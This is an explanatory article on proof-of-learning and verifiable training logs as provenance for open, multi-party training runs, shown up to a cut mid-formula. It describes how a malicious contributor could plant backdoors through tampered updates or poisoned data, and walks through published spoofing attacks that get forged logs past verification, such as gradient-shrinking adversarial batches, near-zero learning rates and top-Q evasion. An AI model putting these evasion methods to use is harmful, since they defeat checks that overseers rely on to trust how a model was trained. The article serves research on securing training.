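# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training logs as provenance for open training runs

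## What does a training log record, and what could it prove?

A training log records how a developer trained a machine-learning model. It holds copies of the model saved during training, the order of the training data, the settings and the random seeds. Developers already save copies routinely so they can resume training after a crash. The newer idea is to offer the log as evidence. Someone who downloads a finished model can't tell from the file whether the developer's account of its training is true. With a good enough log, that person could choose a part of the training, rerun it and compare the results.

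Verifiable training logs could be useful in open training runs, where outside parties contribute computing power over the internet with little or no vetting. Most of these contributors are strangers to each other, and any of them could covertly tamper with the model. Whether a log would expose this depends on what it records and what someone wants to prove with it.

### One step of training

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a fixed recipe for turning an input into an output with them. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's predictions on that batch are (the loss), and works out for every weight how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight then moves a little way against its slope.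 Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, the paper that first proposed using a log as proof of training, write the step as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \, \nabla \hat{L}_t + z_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $\nabla \hat{L}_t$ is the gradient of the average loss on the batch, $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move, and $z_t$ is noise from the hardware. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498 before noise. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because the batches come in random order.

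Language models mostly use a more complex update rule, most often AdamW. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and the size of the next update depends on both. These averages are the optimizer state. Without them, a saved copy of the weights isn't enough to repeat the next step exactly. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) treats a step as a function that takes weights, optimizer state and a batch, and returns new weights and a new optimizer state. A log then lists the function's inputs and outputs in enough detail for someone else to evaluate it again.

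A random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, often isn't enough to reproduce the training batches, because the same seed can shuffle the data differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders can repeat any step. It notes that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed, and that standard data-loading software changes the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. So a log needs either the exact generator and loading code or, more simply, a list of which examples went into which batch. Jia and colleagues log the list, along with the weights at regular intervals, a fingerprint of each batch's examples, and the settings.

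All of this nearly determines the next weights. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently.

The discrepancy is tiny in a single step, but it grows. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, then repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches in the same order. The distance between the two finished models was about 0.96 of the distance between two models trained with different random starts and different batch orders. When they instead repeated single steps, restarting from the recorded weights each time, the error on the same scale was about 0.001. Summers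 and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing one bit of the starting weights, which is less than ordinary rounding changes, leads to a vastly different final model.

A log needs checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, close enough together that a verifier can restart training from one and land near the next before rounding errors build up. The stretch between two checkpoints is called a segment. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer records the weights and optimizer state at the start of each segment, the list of batches, and the weights at the end.

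### Splitting the run among strangers

Ordinary large-scale training connects thousands of chips with very fast cables, because the chips exchange gradients at every step. Home and office internet connections are far too slow for that. The usual way round it comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*. Each participant downloads the current shared weights and trains alone for a few hundred steps on its own portion of the data. It then submits one update, the difference between the weights it started from and the weights it ended with. A coordinator, or the participants' own software, averages the updates and applies the average to the shared weights:

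$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\theta - \theta_r)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $\theta_r$ for the weights that contributor $r$ ended with, $R$ for the number of contributors and $\alpha$ for a second learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new shared weights are simply the average of everyone's weights. (Douillard and colleagues add momentum to this merging step, so the merge has an optimizer state of its own.) With eight participants and 500 local steps between merges, their method did as well as training that exchanges gradients at every step, with 500 times less communication.

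In the common scheme, participants train separately and then merge their results. This section uses an invented run of that kind to make the later arithmetic easier to follow. The run is close in size to INTELLECT-1, a real 10-billion-parameter run with up to 14 participating sites. Other designs, such as the one in *Agora* (2026), split the model so that no participant ever holds all the weights, and a log of such a run would look rather different.

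| The example run | |
|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 10 billion |
| Contributors | 20 |
| Local steps per contributor | 100,000 |
| Local steps between merges | 100 |
| Rounds (merges) | 1,000 |
| Submitted updates | 20,000 |
| Shared checkpoints | 100, one every 10 rounds |
| Tampered updates | 10, all from one contributor |

The dishonest party, contributor 7, submits 1,000 updates over the run, like everyone else, and 10 of its updates are bad. Those 10 make up one in 2,000 of all submissions, but each has a weight of one twentieth in its round's merge.

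Suppose a verifier wants to re-run what contributor 7 did in round 418. The latest shared checkpoint dates from the end of round 410, so the verifier first has to rebuild the shared weights as they stood seven merges later. If the log includes all 140 updates from those seven rounds, the verifier can average each round's updates and add the result to the weights. If the updates were deleted to save space, the verifier has to redo the 14,000 training steps that produced them before starting on contributor 7.

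Each participant starts a round from private state as well as the shared weights. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that each participant in a DiLoCo run carries its optimizer state over from one round to the next. That state stays on the participant's machine and appears in no shared checkpoint. Compression adds more private state. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds, so an update depends partly on leftovers from earlier ones. A log that omits these private states may be useless for checking an individual participant's work, even if it is otherwise complete.

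An open run's log also has to cover events that a single developer's log never contains. Federated learning is a related set-up in which each participant trains on its own private data. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of the field by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, lays out a record for each round: who submitted what, which submissions the coordinator admitted, how it combined them, and which checkpoint came out. The list of admitted submissions is easy to overlook, but it matters because a coordinator that quietly drops or double-counts a contributor changes the model even when every contributor behaves correctly.

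### Making the record hard to alter

A log on somebody's hard disk is worth little if its owner can edit it later. Four standard tools from cryptography deal with that.

A *hash* is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight in a checkpoint will almost certainly change its hash. NIST, the US standards institute, also requires that it be computationally infeasible to find two files with the same hash. Anyone who holds the hash of the round-410 checkpoint can therefore tell, years later, whether a given file is that checkpoint.

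A *digital signature* is a value that a contributor computes from a file using a secret key. Anybody can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature identifies the signer, reveals later changes to the file, and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party who signed it. If contributor 7 signs its update for round 418, it can't easily deny later that it sent the update.

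To build a *Merkle tree*, one hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. One root can cover all 20,000 submissions in the example, and showing that a particular update is among them takes about 15 hashes instead of the full list. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) uses a Merkle tree for training data, with one entry per labelled sample, so that changing a single label changes the root.

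A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash or a Merkle root, that someone publishes before revealing the underlying record. The publisher can't later produce a different record that matches it, and mixing in a random number before hashing keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. The organiser of the example run could commit to the data order before round 1 and couldn't later claim a different one. *OVIG* (2026) takes a similar approach, putting the roots on a public blockchain and keeping the large checkpoints and data elsewhere.

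The rounding noise described above makes it hard to check a re-run with hashes, because a difference in the last digit of one weight produces a completely different hash. A verifier who re-runs a segment on ordinary software therefore has to measure the distance between the two sets of weights and decide how large a difference to accept. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by forcing every chip to add numbers in the same order, which makes the results identical to the last bit.

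A more basic limit is that Contributor 7 can hash, sign and commit to a tampered update as easily as an honest one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which builds a training ledger from these tools, acknowledges that the ledger establishes the integrity of the record but doesn't prove that the computation behind it was correct.

### Five claims a log might support

"This model has a verified training log" sounds like one claim. At least five different ones can hide behind it:

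1. The contributors and the coordinator computed what they declared (the computation claim).
2. They used the data they declared, and no other (the data claim).
3. A named party did a given piece of the work (the identity claim).
4. The finished model contains no planted behaviour, meaning none that somebody deliberately trained into it (the absence claim).
5. A given party caused a given behaviour (the attribution claim).

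Re-running tests the computation claim most directly. In an open run, that claim covers both the merge and the local training. Anybody with the 20 updates from a round can redo the merge, since it is only averaging. Redoing the local training, which is where contributor 7 cheats, takes far more compute and requires GPUs. A verifier who re-runs one of the 10 bad segments should get different weights from the ones in the log, but will find nothing wrong in any of the other 19,990.

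Rizzini and colleagues observe that a proof of correct local training does not confirm which dataset was used unless the contributor has separately committed to one. Suppose contributor 7 trains on its own text instead of its assigned text and enters that text's hash in the log. A verifier who asks contributor 7 for the data will get the substituted text, re-run the step, and obtain exactly the recorded weights. The verifier will detect the substitution if the organiser committed to the data assignment beforehand and the verifier uses the organiser's copy. Of the 13 systems in the survey, all of which rely on cryptographic proofs or secure hardware, ten address correct merging, six address correct local training, and only two tie participants to a fixed dataset.

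The log relies on signatures to identify contributors, but a signature only identifies a key. In a run with little vetting, one person can hold several keys or lend one out. A signature also doesn't show that the signer did the work. The organisers of Covenant-72B test whether each update improves the model more on the contributor's assigned data than on random data, partly to catch people who resubmit someone else's update.

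The absence claim is about what the weights do, whereas the computation, data and identity claims are about the weights' history. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists proof-of-learning, the verification of training data and the verification of a model's properties as separate problems. Suppose contributor 7 never tampers with an update but gets a few hundred poisoned documents into the public dataset before round 1, and all 20 contributors then train honestly on the declared data. A verifier could re-run all two million local steps and find every one correct, but the model would still have the planted behaviour.

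Donaghy and colleagues say that their log can be used to detect backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only on a chosen trigger) when the attacker used undisclosed data. That condition is important because an auditor can use an exact log to see which documents went into the model, but someone still has to work out whether any of them is poisonous.

Proving the attribution claim means isolating a cause, and merging updates makes that hard. Once a bad update from contributor 7 enters the average in round 418, all 20 contributors start round 419 from weights that include it, and their honest updates build on it from then on. An investigator can use the log to list the signed submissions and repeat part of the run with one of them left out. But in the case of the poisoned dataset, contributor 12 may have validly signed the damaging update after training exactly as instructed on the documents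 the organiser assigned.

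## How does proof-of-learning check a training run?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning for two practical problems, neither of which involved planted behaviours. The first is resolving ownership disputes, such as when a company's model leaks and two parties both say they trained it. The second is checking outsourced work, where a model's owner hands parts of the training to untrusted machines and wants to know whether they ran it as instructed.

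Their solution relies on the thousands of intermediate sets of weights that a model passes through during training. Hardware noise makes these impossible to predict in advance. An honest trainer has them, but a thief who copies the finished model gets only the final set. In a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues compare this to buying a car. You own the car because you spent money on it, and you own the model because you spent computing power on it, with the intermediate weights serving as the receipt.

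The prover holds the log and the verifier checks it. In an ownership dispute, the prover is the model's owner and the verifier might be a court. In outsourced training, the prover is the worker and the verifier is the model's owner. An open training run looks like outsourced training, with contributor 7 as a prover and the organiser as the verifier.

The idea comes from proof-of-work, which Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 to protect email and network services from being flooded with requests. Anyone who wanted to use a service first had to solve a puzzle that took some computation. Proof-of-learning replaces the puzzle with the training itself, which the prover had to do anyway.

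### What a forger knows and wants

Jia and colleagues assume that the forger has the finished weights, the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and the other settings. The forger also has the whole training dataset and may alter it, but lacks the sources of randomness: the initial weights, the batch order, the seeds and the hardware noise. They also assume that the verifier is honest.

The forger wins by getting a log accepted for less than the cost of training. If $C_V$, $C_T$ and $C_A$ are the costs of verifying, of training honestly and of forging, in computation and storage, then the scheme should satisfy

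$$\mathbb{E}[C_V] \le \mathbb{E}[C_T] \le \mathbb{E}[C_A]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, since training is random. Someone who retrains the whole model from scratch and hands in that log hasn't beaten the scheme, because they paid full price. The right-hand inequality should hold for four kinds of forgery:

- *Retraining-based:* the forger recreates the owner's exact log.
- *Stochastic:* the forger finds a different log that ends at the same weights and in which every step is genuine.
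- *Structurally correct:* the log contains steps that no training could have produced, but it passes anyway.
- *Distillation-based:* the forger makes a genuine log for a slightly altered copy of the model that performs equally well.

This threat model suits a thief or a lazy worker, both of whom want to avoid doing the training. It suits contributor 7 much less well, because contributor 7 is willing to run every training step as long as the resulting model has the planted behaviour. Jia and colleagues do consider malicious workers, but mainly ones who return wrong updates to wreck the training, rather than ones who plant a behaviour in a model that otherwise works.

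### Making the log

Formally, the proof is a tuple of four ordered records, indexed by training step:

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathbb{W}, \mathbb{I}, \mathbb{H}, \mathbb{A})$$

- $\mathbb{W}$ holds the weights at regular intervals.
- $\mathbb{I}$ lists which data points went into each batch.
- $\mathbb{H}$ holds a signature of the data in each batch, in practice a hash.
- $\mathbb{A}$ holds auxiliary information: the architecture, optimizer, loss function, learning rate and so on.

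The prover first draws random initial weights using a named method. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the dataset, it shuffles the data into $S$ batches. It adds to $\mathbb{I}$, $\mathbb{H}$ and $\mathbb{A}$ at every step, and to $\mathbb{W}$ every $k$ steps. After the last of $E$ epochs, it encrypts all four records with the verifier's public key, signs the result with its private key, and publishes it with a timestamp or in a public ledger. Encryption stops a rival from copying the log and submitting it as their own, and the timestamp shows who published first.

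None of this changes the training, but frequent checkpoints take up a lot of storage. A run that uses AdamW would also have to save the optimizer state.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) defines a valid log as a sequence of weights and batches in which applying the training rule to each recorded set of weights and its batch gives a result within a set tolerance of the next recorded weights. Each step has to be reproducible, but it need not have happened during training. Kong and colleagues built valid logs for datasets that the trainer hadn't used.

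### Checking it

The verifier works through the log as follows:

1. Check the prover's signature and decrypt the log.
2. Check that the first weights have a legitimate origin.
3. Measure how far the weights moved across each segment, from one checkpoint to the next.
4. In each epoch, rank the segments by that distance and pick the $Q$ largest.
5. For each chosen segment, check the data against its hash, load the starting checkpoint, and repeat the $k$ training steps.

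A segment passes if the verifier's result $W'_{t+k}$ lands close enough to the recorded checkpoint:

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

The distance on the left is the reproduction error and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A single failure sinks the whole log.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes first. Honest training mostly moves in small steps, since large ones tend to overshoot. A forger who skipped most of the training has to cover the missing distance somewhere, and that jump should stand out.

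Jia and colleagues tested this on a simple forgery. The forger trains a stolen model for one more epoch and logs the steps. To give the log a legitimate start, the forger also briefly trains a new model from random weights and puts that log first. Every step in the combined log is real except the jump from the new model to the stolen one. That jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, and far larger than any real step. With a checkpoint at every step, a verifier who re-ran only the largest step in each epoch would catch the forgery after 200 steps. A verifier who re-ran 200 steps chosen at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

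The paper points out a weakness in this rule. A forger who knows $Q$ can take $Q$ genuine steps per epoch with an enormous learning rate. Those steps rank first, so the verifier checks only them, and they pass. Jia and colleagues suggest increasing $Q$, adding some randomly chosen segments, or periodically testing the model's accuracy, which huge steps would probably ruin. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) criticize the rule more strongly in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a follow-up with many of the same authors. A partial check is trustworthy only if the validity of the chosen segments implies that the others are valid too. Ranking considers each segment in isolation, so it doesn't establish this, and they consider choosing a good subset an open problem. Nguyen and colleagues have since switched to random segments, drawn only after the trainer has committed to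 the checkpoints.

The ranking rule looks especially weak for an open run. Contributor 7 has no missing distance to cover, so it can keep its 10 bad updates at an ordinary size. A verifier who always starts with the largest updates would have no reason to check them.

### What a check costs

The verifier re-runs $Q$ segments of $k$ steps in each of $E$ epochs, so the cost grows as

$$O(E \cdot Q \cdot k \cdot C_{|W|})$$

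where $C_{|W|}$ is the cost of one training step for a model of that size. In the paper's main experiments, an epoch has 390 steps and training lasts 200 epochs, 78,000 steps in all. With $Q = 1$ the formula gives:

| Steps per segment | Checkpoints saved | Steps re-run | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 2,000 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 780 | 20,000 | 26% |
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

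The last row is a problem for Jia and colleagues' recommendation to save about one checkpoint per epoch, which needs no extra storage because developers already do it. Each epoch then contains only one segment, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, so a verifier who checks the largest segment of each epoch repeats the entire training. This can be faster than the original run, because many machines can re-run different segments at once from the saved checkpoints, but it takes just as much computation. Verifying with less computation requires many more checkpoints than developers normally keep.

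Counting in epochs also suits image classifiers better than language models. The classifiers in these experiments were trained on every picture 200 times. A large language model may be trained on most of its text only once, so a verifier would have to divide the run into other blocks and apply the rule to those.

A log passes only if every chosen segment passes, so the segments' pass probabilities multiply. If an honest segment passes 99.9% of the time, an honest log with 200 chosen segments will still fail about 18% of the time. The tolerance therefore needs some slack, which also makes forgery easier.

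### Where did the first weights come from?

A thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky initialization. Every logged step would be reproducible, so the verifier also checks the starting weights.

Random initial weights come from a known distribution, usually a bell curve or a uniform spread whose width depends on the size of the layer. The verifier applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. The test gives each layer a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the weights were random draws from that distribution. The log fails if any layer's p-value is below a chosen threshold, which was 0.01 in the experiments. The prover must also choose its initialization method from a public list, because a forger could otherwise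 invent a distribution to match the stolen weights.

The test can detect very small amounts of training. In the smaller of the two networks in the experiments, at least one layer failed after 7 steps on average, when the model classified 10.5% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The larger network failed after one step, at 1.1% accuracy compared with 1% for guessing. So a thief can't pass off a partly trained model as an untrained one, at least not without rearranging it first.

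The significance level seems to need correcting for the number of layers even if the layers were initialized independently, although Jia and colleagues say it needs correcting only if they weren't. With 20 independent layers, each tested at 0.01, an honest starting point would fail at least one test about 18% of the time. A verifier can easily fix this by testing each layer at a stricter level.

Developers often train an existing model further instead of starting from random weights. For this case, Jia and colleagues propose a *chain of trust*, in which the log must come with an earlier published log for the starting model. That log may depend on a still earlier one, and so on back to a random start. A verifier who keeps a list of previously accepted logs only has to check the new one. An organiser who builds on a downloaded model can't complete the chain if its developer never published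 a log.

The probabilities also multiply along the chain. If each of ten logs passes 95% of the time, all ten pass only about 60% of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits long chains, but they had no existing chains on which to measure its practical effect.

### When the data are private

The verifier needs the training data to repeat a step, but the prover may not want to publish them. Jia and colleagues let the prover publish only hashes of the data at first and hand over the data for particular segments when the verifier asks, which they call *lazy verification*. The hashes have to come first because a forger could otherwise publish invented checkpoints, wait to see which segments the verifier picks, and then search for data that produce those checkpoints.

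How much does the verifier get to see? If it re-runs $Qk$ of the $S$ steps in each epoch, and every data point is equally likely to turn up in them, the expected share of the dataset it receives is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

In the experiments' setting with $Q = 1$, the verifier sees about 40% of the training data with one-step segments and over 99% with 10-step segments. The data are reshuffled every epoch, so 200 small samples can together cover nearly all of them. Lazy verification delays disclosure and confines it to the verifier, but it doesn't keep much of the data secret from a verifier who carries out the full check. The paper suggests that prover and verifier could use multi-party computation, cryptographic methods for computing on data without revealing them, though this would require more computation.

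### How close does an honest re-run get?

The check works only if honest re-runs land much closer to the recorded checkpoints than fake ones would. The small image classifier that Jia and colleagues re-ran was ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes. They also re-ran the much larger ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, and both networks trained in batches of 128 for the 78,000 steps mentioned above.

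They measured the errors against a reference distance, $d_{\text{ref}}$, the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20 it was about 71, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences over all of the weights (the $\ell_2$ distance). The normalized error is the largest reproduction error in the log divided by this reference:

$$\|\varepsilon_{\text{repr}}\| = \frac{\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t)}{d_{\text{ref}}}$$

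A value near 1 means that the re-run is no closer to the original than an unrelated model would be. Jia and colleagues report these values:

| Normalized $\ell_2$ error | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The larger network behaves like the smaller one: single steps repeat well and whole runs don't. The bottom row comes from a setting in PyTorch, the software they used, that restricts it to algorithms with less randomness. This helped the small network somewhat, but it slowed training and cost over one percentage point of accuracy. It did nothing for the larger network, presumably because most of the noise there came from operations that the setting doesn't cover. (The makers of OPEN-1B later removed the noise altogether.)

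Errors for longer segments fall in between. With one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below that of a whole run, and for CIFAR-10 it was lower than with the deterministic setting. The learning rate made little difference until it reached 1, where training becomes unstable and tiny discrepancies grow large.

The tolerance has to sit above the largest honest error and below the reference distance:

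$$\max_t \varepsilon_{\text{repr}}(t) < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

For single steps of ResNet-20, the tolerance could be anywhere between about 0.07 and 71, and the choice matters a lot. The blog post puts it about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, which would be 0.7 here. The paper also suggests the average size of a few training steps as a rule of thumb, but that seems too generous. If the tolerance is as large as a typical step, a record could pass even if its weights move one step while the verifier's re-run barely moves. Long segments make this worse because honest errors grow, and the tolerance has to grow with them. Fang and colleagues mention a CIFAR-100 setting, used in someone else's experiments, with segments of 100 steps and a normalized tolerance of 0.1. In that setting, the re-run could miss by a tenth of the distance between two unrelated models and still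 count as a match.

### Why should faking cost as much as training?

According to the abstract of *Proof-of-Learning*, a forger must do at least as much work as honest training takes. The paper supports this claim with two theorems, a conjecture and several experiments, which vary in strength.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and $n$ equally likely outcomes have an entropy of $\log_2 n$. Given the current weights, the settings and the next batch, only the hardware noise $z$ makes the next weights uncertain. Each step therefore adds the entropy of the noise, $H(z)$, and a run of $T$ steps accumulates $T \cdot H(z)$. This linear growth in entropy is the first theorem. If the noise contributed just one bit per step, a run of 78,000 steps could take $2^{78{,}000}$ different courses, so retraining won't reproduce the owner's exact sequence of weights.

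The proof assumes that the noise is independent across steps and always follows the same distribution. Fang and colleagues later called a version of this assumption "(over)simplified", and Zhang and colleagues observed that reproduction errors are usually larger early in training than late. Dropping the assumption probably wouldn't help a forger who retrains the model, since even irregular noise makes an exact match very unlikely. But the theorem only counts the possible sequences and doesn't show that they lie far apart, so a huge number of slightly different runs could all stay within the tolerance of each other. The evidence that they drift apart comes from the experiment with the whole run.

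What about working backwards from the stolen weights? To undo one training step, the forger has to find the earlier weights $W_{t-1}$ that satisfy

$$W_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_{t-1}) = W_t$$

The unknown also appears inside the gradient, and for a neural network nobody has a formula that solves this. The forger has to guess, compute the gradient at the guess, and refine the guess. Each gradient takes about as much computation as one training step, so going back $n$ steps should take at least as much as $n$ steps of training. In the paper's tests it took roughly ten times as much or more. Jia and colleagues conjecture that no numerical method of this kind does better, but they couldn't prove it.

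The paper's second theorem is that the backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one. This again makes recovering the owner's exact log hopeless. It doesn't help against a forger who would accept any valid log, and if anything it helps the forger, because more possible backward paths mean more valid logs to find. The only argument against that forger is the amount of computation a forgery would take.

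A forger might try to save computation by taking fewer, larger backward steps. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits, by going back 50 steps and repeating the experiment 35 times. With learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error quickly became too large. For the ResNets, 50 backward steps gave normalized errors of 0.048 and 0.016, compared with 0.001 and 0.002 for honest single steps. The weights where the backward steps ended also failed the initialization test, with a p-value of around $10^{-28}$ for the worst layer on CIFAR-10. These results are discouraging for a forger using these methods, but 50 steps is a tiny part of a 78,000-step run, and a more sophisticated solver might do better.

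An attacker can also work forwards, training a new model from random weights and steering it towards the stolen one. The simplest way is to add a loss penalty for distance from the stolen weights. But the log has to declare the loss function, and this one would include the finished weights, which an honest trainer couldn't have known at the start. Steering the model through the training data instead is hard, because the penalty doesn't depend on the data and so its gradient can't be used to work out how to change them. Searching for suitable data without gradients took far more computation than training did.

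Jia and colleagues regard working forwards from the initial weights and backwards from the finished ones as the only two realistic ways to produce a sequence of weights. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it rules out some forgeries they thought of, while the claim that forging takes at least as much computation as training is supposed to hold for every possible forgery. Fang and colleagues explain why a general proof is hard. It would have to show that knowing the finished weights gives no shortcut to a valid path that ends there. This is an unsolved problem in learning theory for neural networks, whose training can end in many different places.

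A forger also doesn't need a valid path if the verifier accepts an invalid one. In August 2021, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the claim that forging a log takes at least as much computation as training was unproven, and they presented forged logs that passed verification and took less computation to produce than training.

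## How have proofs of learning been faked?

Researchers call a false training log that passes verification a spoof. Most published spoofs are meant for a thief who wants to use little computation to produce a log that ends in somebody else's finished weights. Running the training backwards takes too much computation, so the thief invents the checkpoints and then looks for a way to make them pass verification.

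### Steps that barely move

Zhang and colleagues borrowed their method from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to see but enough to make a neural network give a wrong answer. An attacker makes one by working out how each pixel affects the network's output and adjusting the pixels accordingly. A forger can alter a batch of training images in the same way until training on it has the desired effect.

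In Attack I, the simplest version, the forger trains a new model honestly for a while and then uses one altered batch to jump to the stolen weights. The attack failed. On CIFAR-10, its normalized reproduction error was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for an honest log that took about as long to produce.

Attack II asks much less of the images:

1. Draw random starting weights from a permitted distribution and rearrange them, so that the largest draw goes where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on down. The initialization test ignores which weight sits where, so the start passes, and it is already closer to the stolen model.
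2. Place checkpoints at even intervals between the start and the stolen weights, with each gap smaller than the tolerance.
3. For every step, take a real batch and alter its images until the gradient is almost zero.

To check a segment, a verifier loads the recorded checkpoint and trains on the altered images, which barely changes the weights. The next recorded checkpoint is within the tolerance of the resulting weights, so the segment passes, even though training on those images would never have led to that checkpoint.

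Shrinking a gradient is fairly easy, because lowering the loss tends to shrink it anyway. On CIFAR-10, ten rounds of alterations cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the measured size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12. Each round takes three gradient computations, and the training step itself takes one more, so a fake step costs $10 \times 3 + 1 = 31$. Honest training takes 78,000 steps at one gradient each. The forger comes out ahead if the number of fake steps $T'$ satisfies

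$$31\,T' < 78{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad T' < 2{,}516 \text{ (approximately)}$$

Attack III alters all the batches in a segment together. With 100 steps per segment, this should allow about 251,600 fake steps for the same price, but 100 batches didn't fit in the computer's memory at once, and the real saving was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues measured these ranges, in fake steps:

| Dataset | Honest steps | Attack II works | Attack III works |
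|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes only | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Below each range, the gaps between checkpoints are so wide that the fake has larger errors than an honest log. Above it, forging takes longer than training. The upper limits come from running times, so some of them exceed 2,516.

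Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier couldn't stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. That seems right for the ImageNet subset, where a fake log can be almost as long as a real one. But on CIFAR-10, the longest fake that still takes less compute than honest training has less than a tenth as many steps as a real log.

The forger also has to be free to alter the data. Zhang and colleagues imagine two hospitals that share patient data. One claims the other's model as its own, and the verifier has never seen the dataset. The attack still worked when the forger and owner used separate parts of CIFAR-10, so comparing their datasets for doctored copies wouldn't help. But a verifier who knows the correct dataset beforehand can stop the attack by checking the images.

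### Two cheaper forgeries

Fang and colleagues agreed that proof-of-learning was broken but thought that Zhang and colleagues had missed the main reasons. They couldn't get Attack I to work either, and suggested that this was because altering images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 whole numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of about 270,000 continuous ones.

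Fang and colleagues object that Attack II needs a loose tolerance, which in turn requires long segments. Zhang and colleagues set the segment length to 100 steps, but the verifier chooses that length. When Fang and colleagues cut the segment length and the tolerance tenfold on CIFAR-100, the attack stopped working.

They also put its computation much higher, at 43 forward passes per round of alterations. A forward pass is one run of the network on a batch, and a gradient takes about as much computation as three. By that estimate, a ten-round fake step takes as much computation as 144 honest steps, and the forgery would match honest training at about 540 fake steps, too few for the attack to work on CIFAR-10. The running times in the table don't fit this estimate, perhaps because many batches needed fewer than ten rounds.

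The *infinitesimal update attack* of Fang and colleagues gets the same result without altering any data. The forger again invents checkpoints on a straight line to the stolen weights, but declares a learning rate close to zero. Whatever data the verifier uses, the re-run barely moves from its starting checkpoint and ends within the tolerance of the next one.

Tightening a fixed tolerance doesn't help, as a rough calculation shows. If the start and the stolen model are one reference distance apart and the log has 78,000 one-step segments, each gap is about 0.000013 on the normalized scale. Honest single steps of ResNet-20 had errors of up to 0.001, about 80 times as large, so any fixed tolerance that accepts the honest log will also accept the fake. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the attack passed at a tolerance of 0.008 even though the verifier re-ran everything. It was more than 40 times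 faster than Attack II because the forger only has to average weights.

They describe the attack as hard to detect, which is true if the verifier looks only at distances. But the log has to declare the learning rate, so a verifier who had agreed on a normal rate beforehand could reject the log without re-running any steps.

Their other attack, *blindfold top-Q*, exploits the rule that the verifier checks only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness, and Fang and colleagues used it to build a working forgery. In each epoch the forger trains for $Q$ genuine segments with a large learning rate. These can lead anywhere, because the forger fills the rest of the epoch with invented checkpoints that return to the planned route, keeping every gap smaller than the genuine updates. With $Q = 5$, the verifier picked the five genuine updates every time and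 never checked the false ones. If each segment is one step long, the forger computes 5 real steps out of 390, or 1.3% of the training. The forger must know $Q$, because a verifier who checked a sixth update would find a false one.

### Repairs and their limits

A fixed tolerance treats a small error the same way whether the model has moved a long way or hardly at all. Fang and colleagues therefore propose a tolerance that scales with the update. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights across a segment and $g'$ is the change in the verifier's re-run, the segment passes if

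$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \cdot \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

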